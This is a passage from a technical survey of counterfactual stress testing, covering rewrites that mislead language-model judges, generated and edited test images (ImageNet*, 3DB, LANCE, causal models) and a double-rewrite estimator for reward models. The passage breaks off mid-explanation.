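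A rewrite could accidentally correct the wrong answer, which would make the judge's choice reasonable. To check this, Lai and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare the conclusions of the two answers in each pair. The conclusions agreed in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of a sample of rewritten ones, so accidental corrections probably explain only a small part of the increase.

The average increase in error rate that Lai and colleagues report is too high, because they kept only features that raised the error rate on the test set and then computed the average on the same test set. Length may also explain much of the effect. On another benchmark, the rewrites raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but only to 27.9% after the researchers cut them to the length of the originals. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the key factor, and cutting the text may also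 have removed some of the added features. But a preference for longer answers explains these numbers at least as well.

They also built a harder benchmark, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so 20.4% of the time. The benchmark includes only rewrites that fooled Qwen3-32B regardless of the order of the answers, so it is better for comparing judges than for estimating how often they fail.

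### What instructions gain and lose

Instructions cover more features than control codes, need no training data and can change several parts of a text consistently, but the edits are harder to limit and verify. Tailor's role labeller can check whether a sentence matches its codes, but no simple rule can confirm that a message is more "colorful" and otherwise the same. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language-model judges, reuses GPT-4 rewrites that were meant to add formatting or references, and warns that they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

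One solution is to restrict where the text can change. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tests for ethnic bias in hiring with 20 résumés in 31 versions each. Only the "Additional Information" section varies. One version has no ethnic marker. The other 30 cover five groups and three levels of explicitness, with two independently written texts for each combination. If both texts have the same effect, their wording is less likely to be the cause. A tester could use a language model to write such passages and a simple program to insert them, though this wouldn't work for features such as tone that run through the whole text.

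### Should a model write its own test?

In Gourabathina and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the counterfactual text and was also one of the models tested on it. It had no obvious advantage, since its accuracy on the stable cases fell about as much as Llama 3.3's. But the two models differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of being tested on its own text.

The risk is greater with judges, because some are biased towards their own text. If a judge is also biased towards the style of a related model, and that model rewrites only the worse answer, the style alone could change the verdict. Lai and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing their Qwen writer with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The error rates of the two judges they tested, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, still rose by an average of 6.3 points, so the effect doesn't depend on Qwen's style.

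Letting the tested model both write the edit and decide the correct answer is especially risky. In *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a model makes the smallest clinical change that should lead to a different answer, then answers the new question. In one case, it doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubles the correct heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. That arithmetic is easy to check, but in general a model that has learned a wrong dosing rule could write an edit based on that rule, give the matching answer and pass. Such a test is useful for measuring whether the model's answers are consistent with its edits, but it doesn't measure whether they are correct.

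The same problem can affect comparisons between generators. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark that uses GPT-4's edits as the reference instead of human ones. A generator that writes like GPT-4 may score well on it even if it shares GPT-4's mistakes.

Using models from several developers to write the edits would show whether a result depends on one model's style. People can check the labels on a sample of the edits. It also helps to have the model that wrote each edit paraphrase the original, so that both texts in the pair are in that model's style.

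## How do dataset interfaces make counterfactual images?

A tester can change the actor in a film review by replacing a name. Moving a photographed dog to a beach is harder, because the edit affects most of the pixels, including the light on the dog's fur. The tester could instead prompt an image generator for "a photo of a dog on a beach". But the generator may produce breeds that are rare in the dataset, so if a classifier does worse on the new images, the breed could be the cause rather than the beach.

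Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, proposed a kind of tool that avoids this problem. A dataset interface takes a dataset, one of its classes and a description of a change, and returns images of that class as the dataset shows it, with the change applied. They set three criteria for a good interface:

1. The images show the requested change.
2. They contain the right object, looking as it does in the dataset.
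3. The interface returns them quickly enough to test many classes and changes.

Older ways of collecting test images each fail at least one of these requirements. Taking new photographs gives the tester a lot of control, but it is slow, and impractical for subjects such as polar bears. Searching the web is fast, but only works if a suitable picture exists. When Vendrow and colleagues searched for plates in unusual settings, the results often lacked either the plate or the setting. A text-to-image generator can combine almost any object with any setting, but the object it generates may differ from those in the dataset.

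### A new word for each class

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to captioned images and train the model to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by the prompt. Vendrow and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022.

Before the prompt can guide the image, a text encoder looks up a vector for each word, called its embedding. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, showed that a useful vector need not belong to an existing word. Their method, Textual Inversion, adds a placeholder word S to the vocabulary and searches for the vector v that best helps the model reconstruct a set of example images:

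v* = argmin_v E[‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖²].

Here z_t is a compressed version of an example image after t steps of added noise, ε is the noise, and ε_θ is the model's prediction of it. The encoded prompt c(y) contains S, so it depends on v. The search changes only v. Because the model stays frozen, it can still draw a beach as well as before.

Gal and colleagues used three to five pictures of one object, such as a particular mug. Vendrow and colleagues instead use the training images of a whole class. They pair these images with prompts such as "a photo of a S", where S is a new word, and adjust the word's vector for 3,000 steps. They can then use S in any prompt, such as "a photo of a S on the beach".

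Vendrow and colleagues did this for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and called the result ImageNet*. Learning the words is slow: Gal and colleagues needed about two hours for each concept, though that was for 5,000 steps. But each word only has to be learned once, and Vendrow and colleagues have released their 1,000 words for others to use.

The vector can capture an object's usual surroundings as well as the object itself. Anything that many of a class's photographs share can end up in the vector if it helps to reconstruct them. This helps to match the dataset but could make some changes harder to apply. Gal and colleagues found that vectors far from those of real words reproduced the examples better but made the images harder to change through the rest of the prompt. A dataset interface therefore has to balance its first two criteria.

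Gal and colleagues also report that the method captures the general character of an object better than its exact shape. That could matter for classes that differ mainly in shape, such as types of aircraft. Vendrow and colleagues learned words for aircraft types and pet breeds, but they present only example images, without measurements.

### Filtering with CLIP

The generator sometimes leaves out the object or the requested change. Vendrow and colleagues filter out these failures with CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors that are similar when the image and caption match. For a dog on the beach, they compare each image with two captions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo on the beach", and keep it only if both similarities are high enough.

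Dataset Interfaces filters the generated images with two thresholds, one for the object and one for the change. The object threshold is the 20th percentile of how well real ImageNet photographs of the class match the caption, so it would also reject a fifth of those photographs. To set the change threshold, the researchers look at a few generated images around each of several percentiles and choose the lowest percentile at which every inspected image shows the change. This threshold depends on someone's judgement of a small sample. Depending on the change, between 29% and 90% of the images pass both filters.

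The filters check that the object and the change are present, but not that everything else stayed the same. For example, an image of an empty plate matches "a photo of a plate" even if the plates in the dataset are nearly always full.

Filtering out faulty images can make a test too easy. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) labelled thousands of generated images by hand to find those that no longer showed the intended class. A CLIP filter that caught 90% of these failures also removed 36% of the valid images. It tended to remove the harder valid images, so a classifier's accuracy appeared to fall less than it did on the hand-labelled set. Dünkel and colleagues then added filters that compare each changed image with its unchanged version. The combined filters caught 88% of the failures and removed only 12% of the valid images.

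They chose their thresholds differently from Vendrow and colleagues, so the 36% doesn't apply directly to ImageNet*, but the bias probably does. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) reports a similar tendency on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, where the generated images with high CLIP scores were closer to typical members of a class than to unusual ones.

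### Plates in the grass

Vendrow and colleagues use ImageNet's "plate" class to show why it helps for generated images to match the dataset. They tested a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on several sets of generated images.

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet*, plate with no change | 90% |
| ImageNet*, plate in the grass | 75% |
| ImageNet*, empty plate | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion with the ordinary word "plate", in the grass | 2% |

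ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, but Stable Diffusion's were almost all empty, even when the prompt was just "a photo of a plate". The learned word produces plates with food, and with these the grass lowered accuracy by only 15 points, while removing the food lowered it by 84. A tester who saw only the last row might therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier can't recognise plates on grass.

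To check this without relying on either generator, Vendrow and colleagues photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass. They present the photographs as further confirmation that the plates' emptiness caused the failure. This is a spot check, since they report the classifier's answers for individual photographs rather than its accuracy over many.

An empty plate is still a plate, so the 2% does reflect a real weakness. Similarly, adding "and false is not true" in the NLI test exposed a problem other than the one it was designed to find. In both cases, identifying the cause requires a further comparison.

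One such comparison would test the classifier on Stable Diffusion's images of plates without any grass. Vendrow and colleagues found that accuracy on the images generated from ordinary words was low whatever the change, so the test would have shown that grass did not cause most of the errors. It would not have shown how much grass matters, though, because accuracy was already so low that grass could barely reduce it.

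The 15-point fall may itself include other effects. For example, if the interface's plates held slightly less food in the grass images than in the others, part of the fall would again be due to the food.

### Do the images match the request?

Vendrow and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to check images for five changes: "at night", "blue", "in the beach", "in the snow" and "sketch". Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object or change. Five workers judged each grid. The images came from ImageNet*, Bing's image search and LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images that the researchers searched with CLIP. Real ImageNet photographs served as a control.

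Workers selected ImageNet* images more often than Bing images, both for showing the object and for showing every change. LAION images showed the change about as well as ImageNet* images but more often lacked the object. The CLIP filters improved the ImageNet* images in both respects.

The workers judged only whether the object was present, not whether it looked as it does in ImageNet, so an empty plate would have counted as a success. The study therefore tests the first criterion and half of the second.

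Dünkel and colleagues applied the same method to 100 ImageNet classes and compared the results with Stable Diffusion's images for the ordinary class names. The learned words reduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 68% to 74%. A lower FID means that the statistics of two sets of images are more alike. On average, the learned words help, but much less than in the plate example, which Vendrow and colleagues call an extreme case.

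### Twenty-three changes

Once the words exist, a tester can apply the same change to every class. Vendrow and colleagues built a benchmark of 23 changes this way.

| Kind of change | Changes |
|---|---|
| Background | grass, beach, forest, water, road, rocks |
| Weather | snow, rain, fog |
| Lighting | bright sunlight, dusk, night, studio lighting |
| Colour of the object | blue, green, red, yellow, orange |
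| Added object | a person, a flower |
| Style | oil painting, pencil sketch, embroidery |

There are 50 images per class for each change, or 50,000 in total. The code that Vendrow and colleagues released also marks which images failed the filters, so other testers can apply different standards. For each change, the researchers use only classes with at least five images left after filtering, and compare those images with unchanged images of the same classes. Otherwise, a change might look harmless because the difficult classes were missing from one side of the comparison.

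"Dataset Interfaces" tests many ImageNet classifiers on the benchmark and summarises the effect of each change with two numbers. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of model i on the unchanged generated images and bᵢ its accuracy on the changed ones. The absolute impact is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over all models. The slope is β in the line b = α + βa that best fits the models' scores, and it measures how much of one model's accuracy advantage over another on the unchanged images carries over to the changed ones.

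Two changes can have the same impact but different slopes, as in this example with made-up numbers:

| | No change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Stronger model | 80% | 70% | 65% |

Both changes lower accuracy by 10 points on average. For change A, the slope is 1, so the stronger model keeps its full 20-point lead. For change B, the slope is 0.5, so the lead shrinks to 10 points. A developer who improves ordinary accuracy can therefore expect the full gain to carry over under change A, but only half of it under change B.

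Vendrow and colleagues found that "in the water" and "studio lighting" had similar impacts, but "in the water" had a higher slope. Lighting changes generally had lower slopes than background changes, and colour changes fell in between. Pencil sketches and embroidery were far from all the other changes in both impact and slope.

They don't explain why lighting has lower slopes. Stronger models may owe part of their lead to fine detail on the object, such as texture, which unusual lighting can hide but a new background leaves visible. Faulty images could also contribute. If a fifth of the images for some change no longer show the object, every model will get nearly all of those wrong, which reduces the slope by about a fifth. If the filters let through more faulty images for lighting than for backgrounds, that alone would make the slopes differ.

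The severity of the change matters too. A prompt such as "in the snow" doesn't specify whether a few flakes are falling or the object is half buried, so the impact of snow depends on how the generator usually draws it. To control severity, Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench, which extends the ImageNet* method. They add small adapters to the diffusion model that strengthen a change gradually, and use them to apply 14 styles and weather conditions at five levels of severity. The slopes varied with both the type of change and its severity. For graffiti style, the slope was higher when the change was stronger. A ranking of changes by slope may therefore hold only for the severities tested.

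The ranking of models can also depend on severity. With a mild painting style, an early vision transformer called ViT did better than the other architectures compared, but with a strong style it did worse. Averaged over all 14 changes, a ResNet-50 scored 91% on unchanged images and the second-largest version of DINOv2, a more recent model trained without labels, scored 92%. At the highest severity, they scored 72% and 86%.

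This gap may be somewhat too large, because Dünkel and colleagues' filter uses DINOv2's features. It tends to discard images in which those features have changed a lot, which are probably the images on which DINOv2 performs worst. The CLIP filter in ImageNet* could inflate the scores of CLIP-based classifiers in the same way.

### New images instead of edited photographs

ImageNet* generates new images rather than editing existing photographs. Its images of plates in the grass, for example, have no counterparts among the images of plates without grass. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), which edits individual photographs, therefore calls such images "near-counterfactuals".

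Without counterfactual pairs, a tester can't compute a flip rate or consistency. The fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% for plates in the grass could mean that 15% of predictions go from right to wrong, or that 25% do while the 10% that were wrong become right. The interface can't tell these cases apart, so it can't establish counterfactual invariance. It can show that a change lowers average accuracy if the two sets of images are otherwise alike.

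Dünkel and colleagues show that adding a few words to the prompt can rearrange the whole scene, even when both images start from the same random noise. Their adapters keep the layout more stable by leaving the first quarter of the noise-removal steps unchanged. The researchers still warn that some failures may be due to features that the generator associates with the requested change rather than to the change itself.

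### Do newer generators still need the learned words?

Although image generators have improved greatly since 2022, *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that newer ones tended to produce worse training data when prompted only with ordinary class names, such as "plate". The paper used thirteen open models from 2022 to 2025 to generate images of 200 ImageNet classes, trained classifiers on those images and measured their accuracy on real photographs. The newer models followed prompts more closely, but their images clustered around a narrow, attractive style and covered less of the variety in ImageNet.

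In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained only on images from Z-Image-Turbo, a fast generator, recognised 14.0% of real photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 77.1% for one trained on real images.

These experiments train classifiers on generated images, while a stress test uses such images to evaluate a classifier that has usually been trained on real photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on real photographs and found that they did comparatively well on the generated images. A test built from class names may therefore often be too easy, because it leaves out unusual examples. The plates were an exception, because the generator typically produced a kind of plate that is rare in ImageNet.

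Adamkiewicz and colleagues reduced the mismatch with detailed captions. They had a language model describe real ImageNet photographs and used the descriptions as prompts, which brought the generated images closer to the variety of the real ones. The captions hardly improved textures and other fine details, however, which remained less realistic. A tester who has the dataset could use the same method and add the requested change to each description.

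Even imperfect images can be useful for comparing classifiers. *ImageNet-D* (2024), a later test set, relies on such images, using diffusion models to vary backgrounds, textures and materials. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a classifier's error on images from modern generators at least roughly indicates its error on real ones. That result comes from classifiers trained on generated images, so it only indirectly supports using generated images to test classifiers trained on photographs.

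## How else can counterfactual images be made?

Other methods, unlike dataset interfaces, produce counterfactual pairs by starting from one photograph or scene and changing part of it. These methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

| Method | What stays fixed | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | Every setting of the scene except the chosen one | A 3D model of each object |
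| Cutting and pasting | The object's pixels | An outline of the object |
| Editing a caption | The photograph's rough layout | A text-to-image model |
| Causal model | Everything that the chosen feature doesn't affect, as far as the model can infer it | Labelled images and a causal graph |
| Editing a representation | The other features that a vision model encodes | A decoder that turns the representation back into an image |

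### Rendering from 3D models

Rendering gives the most exact control. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, built a tool that works in five steps:

1. The user collects 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise, and environments to put them in.
2. The user lists the settings to vary, such as orientation, zoom or texture.
3. A search policy picks combinations of these settings, and the tool renders them.
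4. The user loads a classifier, and the tool records its predictions.
5. A dashboard shows which settings and combinations caused errors.

Researchers tested a ResNet-18 that scored 69.8% on ImageNet. In one experiment, they covered everyday objects such as mugs and hammers with animal skins without changing the objects' shapes. Among images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, accuracy fell by 90–95% for every skin. The new predictions usually matched the texture better than the shape.

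The effect of the background was harder to interpret. Leclerc and colleagues rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains, although a classifier that relies on context should do best indoors, where people usually photograph mugs. The likely reason is clutter, since accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges. Changing the environment therefore changes both the kind of place and the amount of clutter, and exact control over the scene doesn't separate their effects.

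Rendering can also reveal failures that occur only when two things change at once. The classifier usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but it failed in one sunlit mountain scene. Separate tests of zoom and background would have missed this.

The main drawback is the need for 3D models. Leclerc and colleagues collected them for only 16 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a single 3D model may not represent its class well. On a plain white background, the classifier recognised the rendered mug 13.4% of the time and the bowl 17.5%, compared with 42% and 84% for ImageNet's photographs of those classes. It also did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, which Leclerc and colleagues suspected was because ImageNet's mugs usually contain coffee, much as its plates usually have food on them.

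Newer tools automate more of the work. *BYO-Eval* (2025) builds scenes in the 3D program Blender from configuration files, to test models that take both images and text. In *Spatial-Zero* (2026), a model writes the Blender program. The renderer records where every object and camera is, so a fixed program can compute the correct answers to questions such as whether one object is left of another. *Ultimate3D* (2026) renders an object at an exact angle and distance, then uses the rendering to guide an image generator. *Spatial-Zero* and *Ultimate3D* produce training data, but a tester could use the same methods.

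### Cutting and pasting backgrounds

A cheaper method is to cut the object out of a photograph and paste it onto another background. The object's pixels don't change, but neither does the light on them, so a dog photographed at noon still looks sunlit on a beach at night. (3DB avoids this by lighting each object to match its environment.)

Pasting also leaves seams. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) treats each pixel as entirely object or entirely background, which puts a hard edge around soft outlines such as fur. A classifier might respond to that edge instead of the new background.

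*Noise or Signal* (2020) controls for this with two sets of pasted images. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from the object's own class, and in Mixed-Rand it comes from a random class. Both sets have seams, so the difference in accuracy between them measures reliance on the background:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Suppose a classifier scores 95% on the original photographs, 88% on Mixed-Same and 75% on Mixed-Rand. The effect of the background is the 13-point gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the originals would overstate it at 20 points, because the other 7 probably come mostly from the pasting.

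The gap still combines two effects, because a random background removes a helpful clue and often adds a misleading one. *How Far Is Too Far?* instead uses plain black, plain white or random noise as the background. These backgrounds provide neither kind of clue, but the resulting images don't look like photographs.

### Changing one element of a caption

LANCE, the method that Prabhu and colleagues developed, lets a tester edit a photograph through its caption:

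1. **Caption.** A captioning model describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. **Edit.** A 7-billion-parameter Llama model changes one element of the caption: the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the domain (for example, from a photograph to a painting). A filter rejects edits that alter the correct label or barely change the meaning.
3. **Invert.** LANCE runs Stable Diffusion in reverse to find noise that would produce this photograph, and tunes the process until the reconstruction is close.
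4. **Regenerate.** Stable Diffusion starts from the same noise with the new caption. For some of the steps, it reuses internal attention maps from the original, which preserve the layout. Large edits, such as a new background, need less reuse, so LANCE tries several amounts.
5. **Filter.** LANCE keeps the edit only if, in CLIP's vectors, the change from the old image to the new one points in a similar direction to the change between the captions, and the new image matches the new caption better than the old one.

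Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on only about 600 example edits from GPT-3.5. They tested four image classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes where classifiers are known to rely heavily on context.

| Model | Original | Reconstructed | Random word changed | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
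| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

LANCE's images lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 points. Images that Stable Diffusion regenerated from the original captions had almost no effect, so inverting and regenerating a photograph does little by itself to lower accuracy.

The edits could still have damaged the object. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. If the other 5% no longer showed the right class, that alone would lower an accuracy of 80% by about 4 points, which is most of the smallest drop in accuracy. The sample is too small to determine how much of the drop such damage explains.

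Background edits had the largest effect on the models, followed by changes of domain. Prabhu and colleagues measured the effect as the absolute change in the model's confidence in the correct class, so increases count as well as decreases. Background edits were also rated lowest for carrying out the request, partly because they sometimes altered the wrong region. Some of their effect may therefore come from changes to the object.

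Individual pairs can suggest more specific weaknesses. A ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same scene with schnauzers, perhaps because schnauzers rarely pull sleds in ImageNet.

### Current editors and vision-language models

Current image editors accept a photograph and an instruction, so the tester no longer has to handle captions and inversion. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) uses the editor Qwen-Image-3.0 to make label-changing edits. For each multiple-choice question about a photograph, a model picks a wrong option and writes an instruction for one local edit that would make that option correct. Editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images and cost about 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per successful edit.

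Some edits are much harder than others. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports how many generated images were good enough to use:

| Feature changed | Images accepted |
|---|---|
| Shape | 90.2% |
| Colour | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 50.6% |
| Spatial relation between objects | 38.5% |
| Number of objects | 36.4% |

These rates suggest that generators tend to return to familiar arrangements, though some images were rejected only because they were ambiguous or poor. The same study also used the image model to regenerate the unedited photographs, so that both kinds of image would share the model's style. This serves the same purpose as LANCE's reconstructions.

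*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image to edit images for testing vision-language models, which answer questions about images. To check that each edit is local, it measures the share of pixels that changed inside and outside the target region. It first aligns the original and edited images, because editing can shift the whole picture slightly.

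Vision-language models similarly tend to give the familiar answer, such as "four" when shown a five-legged dog and asked how many legs it has. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested eight models and found this tendency strongest for counting and fashion. Showing the original and edited images together improved accuracy for seven of the eight, but didn't consistently stop them from giving the familiar answer. Questions about types of medical image were difficult even when the images were unedited, so a wrong answer about an edited one is weaker evidence that the model ignored the edit.

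### Generating from a causal model

Text-guided editors can change more than the prompt asks for. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, Stable Diffusion also altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) argue that a prompt doesn't specify what causes what, so the generator has to rely on correlations in its training data.

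They instead specify the causes in a graph. An image x is a function of its direct causes, or parents, and of unobserved factors ε:

x = f(ε, parents).

In their model of faces, the parents include whether the person is smiling and wearing glasses. Generating a counterfactual takes three steps, the same ones that Kusner and colleagues use for fairness:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the unobserved factors from the original image and its parents: ε = f⁻¹(x, parents).
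2. **Action.** Change one feature, such as the smile, and update any features that depend on it. The graph states that smiling opens the mouth, so the mouth changes too.
3. **Prediction.** Generate the new image from the same ε and the new parents.

Specifying a causal graph doesn't remove every learned correlation. In early experiments, changing a smile sometimes made hair or glasses disappear. Rasal and colleagues reduced this by adding sex, lipstick, baldness and hats to the model as further parents and holding them fixed. The tester therefore has to anticipate which features an edit might disturb, and needs labels for them.

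The usual way to infer ε is to run the diffusion model in reverse, as LANCE does. The resulting noise mostly captures low-level structure, so an edited face may look like a different person. Semantic abduction adds a second code to preserve high-level characteristics such as facial structure. An encoder computes this code from the original image, and it stays fixed throughout generation.

To test how well this works, Rasal and colleagues compared each edited face with a reconstruction of the original using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. They also used a separate classifier to check whether the face had glasses or no glasses, as requested. "Guidance" is how strongly the requested features influence the generated image.

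| Unobserved factors | Guidance | Glasses as requested (F1, out of 100) | Difference (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | None | 94.1 | 0.119 |
| Noise only | 3 | 99.3 | 0.197 |
| Noise and semantic code | None | 93.3 | 0.077 |
| Noise and semantic code | 3 | 97.7 | 0.107 |

The semantic code reduced the difference by 35% without guidance and 46% with it, but the edits succeeded slightly less often. Some difference is unavoidable, because adding glasses changes the face. A lower LPIPS difference can also mean that more edits failed. For smiles with guidance, the semantic code cut the difference from 0.161 to 0.077, but the success score fell from 99.6 to 95.7.

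The images were only 64 pixels wide, and Rasal and colleagues didn't run a text-guided editor on them. Their measurements show that the semantic code helps preserve a face, but not how much better a causal graph is than a prompt.

They also removed skin markers from mammograms while holding breast density and cancer status fixed. Classifiers can learn to associate these markers with cancer, as they can with the surgeons' ink around skin lesions. The method removed about 95% of triangular markers and 92% of circular ones. A tester could compare a classifier's diagnoses on the original and edited mammograms to check whether they depend on the marker.

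### Predicting performance on real scans

Researchers can check a generated test against real medical images, because hospitals already have scans from different machines. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one of two scanner types. They used a causal model to generate versions of the test X-rays as the other scanner might have produced them, and measured how the classifiers' performance changed. They compared this with the change on real X-rays from the other scanner.

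They ran similar tests for the patient's recorded sex, for both features together, and for scanners in mammography, where the task was to classify breast density. For comparison, they tried five simple edits, such as blurring the image or raising its contrast. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and real changes in performance.

| Feature changed | Causal model | Best simple edit |
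|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| X-ray scanner and recorded sex | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | Lower |

The 0.93 correlation doesn't show that the test can identify which classifier works best on a given scanner. Performance fell when classifiers moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other, and the generated images reproduced both changes. That alone can produce a high correlation across all 18 classifiers.

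Kendall's τ, which compares rankings and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, suggests that this is what happened. Suppose a test always separates the two groups of nine classifiers but orders the classifiers within each group at random. Of the 153 pairs of classifiers, it would correctly order all 81 that span the groups, so its expected τ would be about 0.53. The actual value was 0.49. When both features changed, there were four groups of nine, and the same calculation gives 0.77. The actual value was 0.83, which is slightly better evidence that the test can rank individual classifiers.

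Knowing which scanner will cause problems is useful, but the simple edits mostly failed to predict this. The mammography test got the direction of the change right in 96% of cases but underestimated its size, especially for one older scanner.

The causal model must be trained on images from the target scanner, but these don't need diagnoses, so it would suit a hospital that has many unlabelled images from a new machine. *RoentMod* (2025) combines an existing chest X-ray generator with an existing editing method, so it needs no further training. It changes the diseases visible in an X-ray, so a tester can check whether a classifier for one disease responds to signs of another.

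### Editing a vision model's representation

Another method edits the vector that a pretrained vision model such as CLIP computes for an image. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, January 2026) introduced this method, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) extended it.

The method uses a dictionary of directions in the vector space, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept, such as hair colour. If z is the image's vector, v_k is a direction and c_k is how far the image lies along it, the edited vector is

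z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k)v_k.

In the October version, c′_k is the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. This makes the edit large enough to see but keeps that feature within its normal range. A diffusion model then turns z′ into an image, reusing noise from the original to preserve its pose and layout. Because the edit follows one direction at a time, it can change hair colour without changing gender, even if the two are correlated in the data.

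It is also fast, because each edit takes one calculation instead of a search. The strongest competing method in Bender and colleagues' comparison is SCE, which adjusts the image step by step until the classifier's prediction changes. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues developed SCE to explain classifiers (*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, 2025).

| Images | New method, per second | SCE, per second |
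|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | 47.8 | 0.02 |
| Faces | 14.3 | 0.02 |
| Tissue samples | 0.35 | 0.02 |

On faces, SCE changed the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy more often, in 96.5% of cases compared with 58.9%. This difference matters less for a stress test, which doesn't need the prediction to change.

In the October paper, Bender and colleagues also searched for features that a classifier relies on. One classifier used features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, to tell freight cars from passenger cars. They started with 6,144 directions and used a linear approximation of the classifier to shortlist candidates. They then generated edited images and counted an edit as successful only if the real classifier changed its answer and the intended feature had also changed.

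For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, the approximation predicted that one direction would change the answer in 309 images, but only 4 passed the last check. A direction for water jets, which the researchers had deliberately made a spurious feature in the training data, passed in 92 of 444.

For the railway cars, the second-ranked direction was rail tracks, a shortcut that nobody had reported before. But the edits often rebuilt the whole scene, and many left only an empty track, which the classifier labelled a freight car. Neither label is right for an image with no car, so these edits show that the classifier associates tracks with freight cars, but not that tracks cause mistakes when a car is present. The classifier misclassified only 2 of 45 real photographs with tracks.

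## Did the edit change only what it should?

Unintended differences, such as the missing trains in the railway images or the empty plates in the grass, are harder to see in text. When a language model makes a film review negative, it may also correct the spelling, shorten the text or make it more formal. If a classifier's prediction then changes, any of these differences could be the cause.

A tester therefore needs to check whether the target feature changed and whether anything else did. Readers can usually see the first in the edited text. The second is much harder to check, because a text has many other features, and a reader who is checking the sentiment may not notice that two typos have disappeared. The model under test may still respond to such changes.

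Yang and colleagues argue that an edit to a text always changes more than the intended feature. A patient's gender has to be expressed in particular words, and a model may react differently to "male patient" and "he". In causal inference, an intervention that bundles several changes like this is called a compound treatment. The remedies they consider include defining the edit so narrowly that its wording no longer matters, showing that the effect is stable across different wordings, and comparing that effect with the effect of harmless edits.

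### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a method that tolerates off-target changes instead of trying to prevent them. They used it to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Suppose we want to know how much positive sentiment adds to the score on average. There are three ways to estimate this.

The naive estimator needs no edits. It takes the average score of the positive texts in a dataset and subtracts the average score of the negative ones. If the negative texts also have more typos, the result includes the effect of the typos.

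The single-rewrite estimator compares each text with an edited version of itself. If R is the score, y is a positive text and y⁻ is its negative rewrite, the estimated effect for that text is

R(y) − R(y⁻).

This removes the differences between one reviewer's writing and another's, but it adds any off-target changes that the rewrite introduced.

The double-rewrite estimator, which is the one that Reber and colleagues propose, asks the language model to make the negative rewrite positive again. If y⁻⁺ is the result, the estimated effect is

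R(y⁻⁺) − R(y⁻).

The comparison no longer uses the original text's score. Both remaining texts come from the language model, so if the model corrects spelling whenever it rewrites, it does so in both and the effect cancels out. For a text that starts out negative, the same steps run in the opposite direction. The final estimate is the average over all texts.

To see how this can work and fail, suppose that positive sentiment adds 1 point to a text's score, clean spelling adds 0.5, and nothing else matters. The true effect of sentiment is then 1 point. In the first two rows of this table, the original text is positive and has typos, so it scores 1. In the third row, the original is positive and has no typos, so it scores 1.5.

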